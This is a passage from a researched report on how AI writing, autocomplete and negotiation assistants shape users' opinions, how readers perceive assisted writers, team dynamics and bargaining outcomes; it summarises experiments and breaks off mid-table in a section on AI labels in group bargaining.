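Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose. The people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). That is about the same as half of them moving one step. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

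In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. For example, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and got a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. The opinions of people who used the slanted tool moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it didn't change.

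### Why warnings didn't help

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. People may find it especially hard to notice a slant they share. In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their views, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted them.

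Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias in the writing suggestions before the essay and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reliably reduced the shift in participants' opinions. The researchers had expected the messages to protect people because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

The experiments don't show why the warnings failed. One plausible reason is that a warning about bias doesn't supply the arguments the tool leaves out. The writer still has to think of them, and the next suggestion appears as soon as they pause to do so. Another is that writers who see the message after finishing the essay have already spent several minutes thinking mainly about one side.

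More specific corrections have worked elsewhere, such as in the conspiracy experiments, where a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. A slanted writing tool's suggestions may be true but one-sided, so an equivalent might be to show the writer the strongest points on the other side. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need help at the moment a biased suggestion appears.

Warnings about biased AI can work. The one DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made ChatGPT less persuasive, but ChatGPT was openly correcting participants' beliefs, so they knew what to resist. A person who accepts half a sentence from autocomplete may not think of it as an argument.

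### Judging instead of composing

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how people write with slanted autocomplete. They had 19 people use it to write about social media, then interviewed each one while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

In the standard psychological account of writing, people search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. The suggestions interrupted that search. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said, and another typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing. Judging the suggestions also took time. In the logs, people with the tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone.

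Most interviewees accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their point. They often changed the wording or added an example from their own life, but kept the idea. They felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about its harms because they "weren't wrong".

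Writers who accept only the suggestions they believe can still end up with a one-sided text if the tool offers only some of the ideas, because checking each suggestion doesn't show them what is missing. Suppose the nurse would agree with six points about twelve-hour shifts, three in favour (more days off, fewer handovers, less commuting) and three against (tiredness, childcare, mistakes late in the shift). If the tool suggests only the points in favour and she relies on it for ideas, her comment will contain three sincere arguments for the change and none against.

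Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Some participants who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a counterargument, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logs. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and friendship. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high as if they had seen none. The odds that they mentioned it in words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, those ratios correspond to about 50% and 29%.

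These ratios don't establish that the suggestions caused people to write about the topics. Autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed, so someone who begins a sentence about addiction tends to get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the two slanted tools gives better evidence, because the 2023 experiment assigned people to them at random. People with the critical tool wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable tool wrote more about global connections, so the tools probably changed what people wrote about. But Bhat and colleagues didn't test whether the interruptions or the change of topic caused the later shift in opinion, and they describe their work as "not strictly causal".

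### Three explanations for the shift

Slanted suggestions could change a writer's opinion in several ways, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: the suggestions bring one side's points to mind and crowd out others | Opinions shift even if people accept no suggestions, and suggested topics appear in the text they type themselves | Both happened |
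| Inference from one's own text: people read what they wrote and conclude that they believe it | Opinions shift only if the text changes | Unclear |
| Exposure: the suggestions contain arguments that persuade people | A list of the same arguments works as well | The list had a weaker effect |

Exposure to arguments probably explains part of the shift, but not all of it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the Williams-Ceci study, concluded that the information in the suggestions did not fully account for their influence. But the comparison with the list is imperfect, because people may skim a list at the start of a task yet read a suggestion that appears mid-sentence as they write.

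It is harder to tell from the evidence whether people infer their opinions from what they write. About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the standardised-testing experiment accepted no suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. They can't have inferred their views from accepted suggestions, but the suggestions may have changed what they typed, and they could have inferred their views from that. This group was also self-selected. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them, so the people who accepted none probably started further from the suggested position. That makes it less likely that their opinions only appeared to shift because they already held that position.

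A related explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. According to this theory, people who write an argument they disagree with change their opinion to match it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory without AI, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay. But stressing that writing the essay was voluntary made no significant difference. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change when people feel free to refuse, because people who feel forced can blame the instructions.

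People should also infer less about their own views from a text they felt forced to write, because it is then weaker evidence of those views. The result therefore fits the attention explanation somewhat better, since people have to think of arguments for one side to write the essay whether or not they feel free.

The evidence favours attention as the main explanation, with the arguments themselves having a smaller effect, but no experiment has isolated the role of attention. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that their experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. A future experiment could ask some participants to list their own points before any suggestions appear. If attention is the main cause, those participants' opinions should shift less than other participants' opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his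 own thoughts.

### Whether ordinary tools lean

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers slanted the tools on purpose. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3's suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for one side, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep them slanted. An ordinary autocomplete tool might therefore reinforce the view a writer has started to express more than it pushes everyone in the same direction.

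A drafting tool can more easily introduce an opinion of its own, because the user may give it a subject and no opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with neutral requests to write about 212 political issues. Each model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each of those issues took the same position. That position was often neutral, but GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 issues. Few people would object to some of these positions, such as its opposition to domestic violence.

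Those models date from 2024. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for six newer models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and letters. The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts fell into the same category.

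| Model | Neutral or balanced | Supportive | Any clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 49 |

The many proposals that the models supported include both left-wing and right-wing ones, so this support doesn't amount to a political leaning. No model was significantly closer to one party than to the others. But the choice of tool could matter a good deal on particular issues. For example, Grok's texts supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while those of the other five models were close to neutral on average.

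The test may overstate how much the models favor one side without being told to. One of its "neutral" requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a supportive answer. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns that tests of writing assistance mostly measure whether a model follows an instruction to take a side. An AI system also classified the Swedish texts, and human readers had not yet completed the planned check.

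Ordinary tools can also make a text less likely to take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who used it to generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. These heavy users chose to rely on the tool, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

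In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem by having three models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and moved the essays in the same direction, towards support for the cars. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models sometimes changed a claim.

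These studies measured what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. Ordinary tools could influence opinions in the same way as the deliberately slanted ones, but the effect is probably smaller when their suggestions are balanced or follow the writer's own view.

### How long the shift lasts

The slanted-autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or months. The closest evidence comes from studies of conversations. Velez and colleagues studied hidden slant on social media, and Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on policy conversations. In both cases, the effects had mostly faded within months.

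Opinions that people have put into their own words might last longer, particularly if they later defend them in public. Autocomplete could also renew its effect on a writer's opinion each time they write about the subject. But most everyday messages are not about political issues, so a person who uses autocomplete all day may seldom see a suggestion about the death penalty or fracking.

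## How AI help changes what people say to and think of each other

When a nurse comments on a proposal for twelve-hour shifts, her manager reads the comment for her view and for signs of what she is like. A clear, confident comment suggests that she knows the subject, and a careless one suggests that she doesn't much care what the hospital decides. If an assistant wrote the comment, some of those signs come from the assistant.

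A message is better evidence about its sender when it is hard to fake. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more time and effort. An assistant can write a thoughtful apology in seconds, so readers learn less about the sender from the same words. Readers can allow for this only if they know or suspect that the sender had help.

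### How assisted writers come across

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* measured how AI help changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions when the readers don't know about the help. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit the result.

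A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both kinds of paragraph, with no mention of AI. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would be unlikely to send the AI version. The table shows some of the differences in how the same writers came across.

| Impression | Change with AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
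| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Assisted writers also seemed more privileged to readers. The odds that a reader placed them in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high. If readers would otherwise think that half of the writers had a degree, they would think that about 84% of assisted writers did. Readers also thought that assisted writers had higher incomes and were more often native English speakers.

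Readers' impressions of the writers matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely when the writers used AI than when they didn't. This suggests that the assistants did more than help people express confidence they already had.

The three assistants changed impressions by nearly the same amount, 8.6 to 8.8 points on average. The amount the writer supplied mattered more. The average change was 10.5 points when the assistant had only a rating to work from, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. The nurse would therefore come across more like herself if she wrote her own draft first. AI also changed impressions most for people whose own writing made a weak impression. Writers at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence without AI gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6.

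### Why writers accept the changes

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But they disliked several of the changes in principle. When asked how acceptable each kind of change would be, they rated seeming clearer 81 out of 100 on average and seeming more extreme 35.

To test whether writers hadn't realised that AI could make them seem more extreme, the researchers warned some of another 669 writers about the unwelcome changes. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Warnings also failed to protect people from slanted autocomplete. The researchers think writers may knowingly accept the unwelcome changes to get the welcome ones. But a general warning doesn't show writers whether a particular paragraph overstates their view, so some may still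 have missed the overstatement.

In a third study, with 769 new writers, the researchers tried to stop the AI from making people seem more extreme. Telling it to preserve the writer's position reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second method, as in the *Levers* experiments, the assistant wrote several versions and a trained model helped to pick one. Another model used the writer's list of reasons to predict how strong the opinion in their own paragraph would seem, and the system picked the version that would seem closest to that. This more than halved the effect, to 3.4 points. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen versions also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard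 to remove one impression and keep the other. A company that trains its assistant on what users prefer would have little reason to adopt the method.

### Trust and persuasion

How assisted writers come across can affect how readers treat them. The researchers gave 802 new readers 20 pence per paragraph and let them pass any of it to the writer. They told readers that the writer would receive three times whatever they passed on and could send some back, so passing on more was a sign of trust. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more for AI-assisted paragraphs than for unassisted ones.

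In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, paragraphs written with AI help also changed opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than those written without it. Both advantages appeared mainly in cases where AI had changed impressions most.

| How much AI had changed readers' impressions | Extra money passed on | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 0.58 pence | None detected |
| Most | 2.49 pence | 2.9 points |

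The researchers conclude that the distortion itself produces these effects. But their measure of distortion includes changes in how clear and informative the text seems, and AI changed impressions most where the writer's own text was weak. So readers may trust well-written paragraphs more and find them more persuasive, whoever wrote them. The extra persuasion may even be fair when someone has good reasons but struggles to write them down. The extra trust is harder to defend, because fluent writing from ChatGPT is no evidence that a stranger will return the money.

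### When readers suspect or know about AI

Some earlier experiments on this question used smart replies, the short responses that some messaging programs suggest, such as "Sounds good!" In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text and randomly decided whether each person could use Google's smart replies. People with access sent about 10% more messages per minute.

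Using more of the AI-suggested replies also led a person's partner to rate them as more cooperative and feel closer to them. This estimate is based on the random assignment of access to the replies.

Suspicion was associated with the opposite effect. The more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner and the less close they felt. Their guesses were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22), so some people were probably judged more harshly for help they never had. But the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random, so people who found their partner cold may have guessed afterwards that the partner had used smart replies.

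In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Pairs given negative suggestions had more negative conversations than pairs given positive ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the suggested messages people sent, not from what they typed themselves. Google's own suggestions sounded positive, but they didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

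Smart replies are only a few words long, whereas Zhu and Molnar tested emails of about 230 words. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a friend's thank-you message or a job application. ChatGPT had generated all of the emails, but Zhu and Molnar varied what they told readers about them.

| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex (in SD) |
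|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex might or might not have used AI | +0.13 |
| AI wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as if he had written the email himself. Reminding people that he might have used AI lowered their opinion of him only about a fifth as much as telling them he had, as if they put the chance at roughly 20%. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. The survey dates from November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since.

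Someone who uses AI to write a personal message has a reason to hide it. For example, a nurse who sends a colleague an AI-written apology may seem insincere if she admits using AI, but she will probably get full credit for the words if she says nothing.

The penalty depends on the kind of message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 280 people to imagine a message from a friend, John, about an event they had organised together. Half saw the message labelled as partly written with AI help. The label reduced John's warmth rating from 5.8 to 4.8 out of 7 when he apologised, and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he gave thanks. When he boasted or blamed the reader, his ratings rose slightly with the label, but not significantly.

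Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message reflects well or badly on the sender. John didn't seem colder when he boasted with AI help, as he should have if people simply thought less of anyone who used AI. There may still be some general penalty, because the AI label lowered ratings of his competence across the four kinds of message, from 4.7 to 4.1. When the researchers asked why he had used AI, the most common answer was that he needed help finding the right words, and few people took it as a sign of bad character.

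Both of these experiments used imagined situations. A real friend would know much more about John than one message reveals, so the label could matter less.

### When an assistant joins a group

An assistant can also affect how colleagues talk to one another when it takes part in their discussion. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (also known as *AI's Social Forcefield*), Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 20 teams of three or four people work on a puzzle over video for 40 minutes. A voice assistant played a recorded message at fixed intervals. The researchers varied whether the messages were helpful and whether the voice sounded human or robotic.

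After each message from the assistant, teams talked more about what it had mentioned and used its terms more often. For example, a team that had been saying "diamonds" might switch to "gems". On average, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term rose by 6 percentage points. It rose by 15 points with the helpful, human-sounding assistant and hardly at all with the unhelpful, robotic one. Teams adopted the terms even though 77% of participants didn't see the assistant as part of the team.

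The researchers also counted pronouns as a sign of how united each team was. Teams with an unhelpful assistant seldom said "we" if it sounded human, but seemed more united if it sounded robotic, perhaps because they could treat it as an outsider. With only five teams in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. Every team also had an assistant, so the experiment can't show how people would have talked without one. Riedl and colleagues accept that written instructions would probably affect a team's language similarly.

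*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared student teams with and without an AI. According to *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026), 16 teams of two students and an AI, and 17 teams of three students, spent 18 minutes discussing a mountain-rescue dilemma by text. The AI, a small Gemini model playing a fellow student, wrote more than anyone else but contributed the least new information. Students in the teams with an AI responded to each other less than those in all-student teams, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They also felt less valued the more the AI dominated the conversation.

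As Graffius points out, the AI took a student's place, so the teams with AI had only two humans. Having one fewer person could explain part of the difference. Adding an AI to teams of three students would be a better test. Other evidence points the same way, though. *Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports that students in all-human teams felt they learned more from each other and considered ideas more inclusively than students randomly assigned to teams with an AI.

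The University of Kansas' *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds* describes a study by Hall, Gardner and Wright in which teams of three ran a simulated factory, with one person each in charge of operations, quality and demand. Some people just followed the AI's recommendations, but most often people used them to start a conversation with their teammates. The researchers found that using the AI could improve coordination and team performance. Hall suggests that new teammates trust each other more readily when AI backs up what one of them says.

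| | Puzzle | Rescue dilemma | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's part | Gave recorded hints | Joined in as a teammate | Recommended decisions |
| Humans per team | 3 or 4 | 2 with AI, 3 without | 3 |
| Length | 40 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 rounds of decisions |
| Main result | Teams adopted the AI's words and topics | People responded to each other less | People coordinated more |

The AI's role in the discussion may explain why the last two results differ. In the rescue dilemma, students had to divide their attention between the AI's messages and each other's. In the factory, the AI's recommendation gave three people with separate jobs something to discuss. But no experiment has compared these two roles on the same task, and the factory teams decided for themselves how to use the AI. The teams that discussed its advice may have been better at working together anyway.

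Groups may also adapt over time. *Out of sync* (2026) followed people who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Their views of the team's collaboration improved, even though they rated the AI's helpfulness low. Teams often work better as their members get to know each other, so the AI may not have caused the improvement. Still, a single 18-minute session can't show whether an early loss of responsiveness lasts.

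### Whether writing is becoming more alike

If millions of people use the same few assistants, their writing could become more alike because the assistants write more of it. People could also start using an assistant's phrases in their own writing and speech.

There is good evidence that AI now writes or edits a large share of new web pages. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran about 490,000 English-language pages through a program that detects AI-written text. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

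Such programs make mistakes, but this one flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By the first half of 2026 it flagged 9% of .com pages, compared with about 1% of pages on American university and government sites. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that the sample probably contains too few pages that require payment or a login. It therefore provides little evidence about private messages.

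Bestvater and colleagues also counted features that are common in AI writing, using only pages published since ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes (long dashes) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before "and" in a list) | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words that AI favours, such as "delve" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
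| Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Pew found that the use of words that AI uses especially often has more than doubled since the first half of 2023, but most of that increase happened within a year. Since the second half of 2023, the use of these words has risen by only about 21%, while the use of em dashes has more than doubled.

These counts combine AI-written and human-written text, so they don't show that people have adopted AI's habits. Suppose AI wrote a third of the pages in 2026 and people still used 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words. The overall figure would be 11.2 if the AI pages averaged about 22 per 10,000 words, or one every 450 words. That rate is quite plausible for a chatbot, so AI-written pages could account for the whole increase.

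Some people may be changing their writing to sound less like AI. In an SFGATE report reposted as Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), Bestvater mentions people who now avoid em dashes. If many writers did this, counts of em dashes and similar features would understate AI's influence on writing.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found that AI assistance made writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings varied less between assisted paragraphs than between unassisted ones on 22 of 29 qualities. For instance, the standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, because AI raised the lowest ratings most. This can help people who write poorly, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell writers apart, such as when an employer compares job applicants.

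People usually choose their spoken words themselves, so speech is better evidence than writing of whether they have adopted AI's phrases. In the same report, the psychologist Roger Kreuz says that people increasingly use words in speech that they picked up from AI. Riedl and colleagues tested this with 97 people who used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had told ChatGPT to be warm and empathetic for some participants and formal for the others. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

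People tend to repeat words like "customer" after such a task whatever the assistant's style, so the researchers counted how many of a person's spoken words had appeared in their own ChatGPT conversation and how many had appeared in one from the other group. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79 words per remark, so people used about one extra word from their own assistant in every five remarks. The difference remained when the researchers removed remarks that mentioned the AI. But the interviews took place straight after the task, and people may drop such words within hours or days.

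## Bargaining with AI help

People who negotiate for themselves can still use an assistant throughout. Before the nurse answers the new hospital's offer, an assistant could look up local salaries or play the recruiter in a rehearsal. It could also infer the hospital's priorities from the recruiter's emails, draft her replies, and propose terms that neither side had thought of.

New terms are especially valuable because they can increase the total gain to both sides. Suppose a hospital worker would give up $1,000 a year to avoid working alternate weekends, but having her work them would save the hospital $4,000 in temporary staff. If the hospital pays her an extra $2,500 to work them, each side is $1,500 better off.

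Negotiators often miss trades like this. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which about one in five deals missed an outcome that both sides would have preferred. The paper gives two main reasons. People hide their priorities, because a hospital that learns the nurse doesn't much mind weekends may offer her less for working them. Searching through many combinations of terms is also hard, even for someone who knows what both sides want.

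Their own experiment used a neutral AI to get around both problems. In pairs, 344 Americans negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time, and people in this group were more satisfied with their final deal than the control group (by 0.74 points out of 7). The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which people's own deals almost never contained.

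The timing probably helped, because a buyer who needs the domain urgently has good reason to hide this while negotiating the price but can admit it once the price is settled. However, the researchers adapted a teaching case, which may have had more room for improvement than an ordinary sale. An assistant that works for only one side also has less information, since it can't interview the other.

### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

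*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Google DeepMind, tested assistants that helped individual bargainers. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players didn't know one another's values. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players' earnings depended on how much the total value of their chips had risen.

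Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. The same Gemini model provided all three:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could choose not to use the help on any turn, so even in the Delegate games they were still bargaining themselves, unlike people who leave a whole negotiation to an agent. The table compares what players preferred with how well their groups did. The last column shows each group's estimated gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

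| Help available | Would choose it for another game | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 53.7% |
| Advisor | 44% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% |

People liked the Advisor best, but groups did best with the Delegate. Those who chose the Advisor often said they wanted to stay in control. They may also not have known that groups did better with the Delegate, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell players how good the AI was.

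The Delegate's advantage is uncertain. The 8.4-point gain over groups without AI was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Judging by the standard error, the data are consistent with a gain of about 1 to 16 points. The figure for groups without AI also comes from an earlier study with the same game and rates of pay but different people. The estimate looks a little high, because groups achieved only 59.5% of the possible gain in a simulation where the AI made every move for all three players, and people in the Delegate games delegated only about half of their offers.

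### What people did with the advice

The AI tended to propose larger trades than people did. Players without help often preferred small, even swaps, which may seem fair but can miss much of the possible gain.

Many players pulled the AI's suggestions back towards this habit. They asked the Advisor for help with 55% of their offers. About 71% of those who asked sent its suggestion unchanged, and the rest were more likely to shrink the trade (49%) than enlarge it (37%). The Coach had even less influence, and only 30.5% of users revised an offer after reading its comments. When responding to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the Coach recommended the opposite.

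Time pressure may have made the Advisor and the Coach less useful. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took about 11 of those seconds to respond, which left less time to consider its response. Players using the Delegate had nothing to consider. Someone with an evening to think over an assistant's suggestion might make better use of it.

Caution could also be wiser in real life than in this game. The players were strangers who would not deal with each other again, whereas the nurse will have to work with the people she bargains with. An even split that gives up some money may help her keep their goodwill.

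### How one person's Delegate can benefit others

About half of the estimated gain from the Delegate went to people who hadn't used it to make any offers. They were about 35% of the players in the Delegate games, and each gained 3.9 points more than players without AI, measured as a share of the group's largest possible gain. The other 65% each gained 2.2 points more. Weighted by their share of players, both groups contributed about 1.4 points to the average gain.

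Non-users can benefit from AI help because a trade can benefit both sides. Suppose Ana values red chips at 10 cents each and green ones at 40, while Ben values red chips at 30 cents and green ones at 20. If Ana gives Ben a red chip for a green one, she gains 30 cents and he gains 10. Cara values green chips at 50 cents and red ones at 20, so she will decline to give up a green chip for a red one.

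| Ana's offer | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Cara's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red for 3 green (her own idea) | 90 cents | 30 cents | 0 | $1.20 |
| 7 red for 6 green (the Delegate's) | $1.70 | 90 cents | 0 | $2.60 |

Ben makes all his own decisions, but he gains an extra 60 cents because Ana used the Delegate. If she had received the same suggestion from an Advisor and cut it back to three for three, both would have gained less.

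Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the non-users' whole gain as a benefit of other people's delegation. The gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and non-users had chosen not to use the Delegate, so they may have been better bargainers. Results from the Advisor games support that possibility. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers as in the Delegate games, and those offers created nearly as much joint surplus, but non-users did no better than people in groups without AI.

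Coloured chips are also much simpler than most things people bargain over. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has registered a randomised experiment with real buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

### Coaching before a negotiation

An assistant can also help someone prepare for a negotiation that they then conduct alone. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a coach called Trucey for people who want to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Trucey asked about the boss's personality, gave advice a little at a time, and then played the boss in a rehearsal.

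The researchers randomly assigned 267 people to use Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT, or a written handbook with the same negotiation advice as Trucey. Everyone had the same amount of time.

| Measure | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fear of negotiating (5-point scale) | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Change in willingness to start a negotiation (5-point scale) | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
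| Change in feeling of empowerment at work | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 74 | 79 | 80 |

Trucey reduced fear the most, but its advantage over ChatGPT was small and statistically borderline, and its advantage over the handbook was negligible. The handbook did clearly better than Trucey on usability and on empowerment, which covers how competent and influential people feel. All three groups became more willing to negotiate, with no significant difference between them.

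The researchers interviewed 15 other people, who liked having all of the handbook's advice in one place and reviewing it at their own pace. They found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented, but valued the chance to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation. These complaints may be easy to address, since an assistant could write a complete guide and then offer a rehearsal.

The study measured how ready people felt to negotiate, but not what they got. A nurse who is less afraid might ask for a raise she would otherwise not have mentioned, or she might just feel calmer while accepting the same salary.

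### Advice on tone

Advice about wording can backfire even when people follow it. In 2023 experiments by Hagedorn and Klinger, 1,532 people in the UK imagined haggling with a repair shop over the price, warranty and delivery time for a bicycle repair. Each wrote one sentence to the shop. For some, a program classified the sentence's tone and recommended the opposite, telling them to sound friendly to make a good impression or assertive to get a better offer. Others received one of these two recommendations at random.

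About 57% of people changed their message when the advice responded to its tone, compared with 36% to 40% of those who got random advice. People were at least as willing to become more assertive as to become friendlier.

Another 408 people then read the messages from the shop's point of view, without knowing about the tool. The friendlier revisions worked as intended, raising ratings of how much the reader would enjoy working with the customer from about 3.8 to 4.6 out of 9. But the assertive revisions, which were meant to win concessions, made readers less willing to grant them. Willingness fell from 5.2 to 4.7 when the advice had responded to the original message, and to 4.2 when it had been random.

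Earlier research found that anger can win concessions because it suggests that the angry negotiator will walk away from a bad offer. That threat may have meant little here, since the readers had no real business to lose. Still, the result shows why users should be wary of general rules about tone. An assistant that has seen only one sentence can't easily tell whether the recipient will read firmness as strength or rudeness.

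### When the other side knows about the AI

In the chip game, nobody could see who was using AI. If others can see it, using AI might put a negotiator at a disadvantage. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 Americans in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. The points lost value over time, which gave everyone a reason to settle quickly.

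The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but people made every move. Players didn't know their own label, so it could affect their results only by changing how others treated them. The table covers groups with both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
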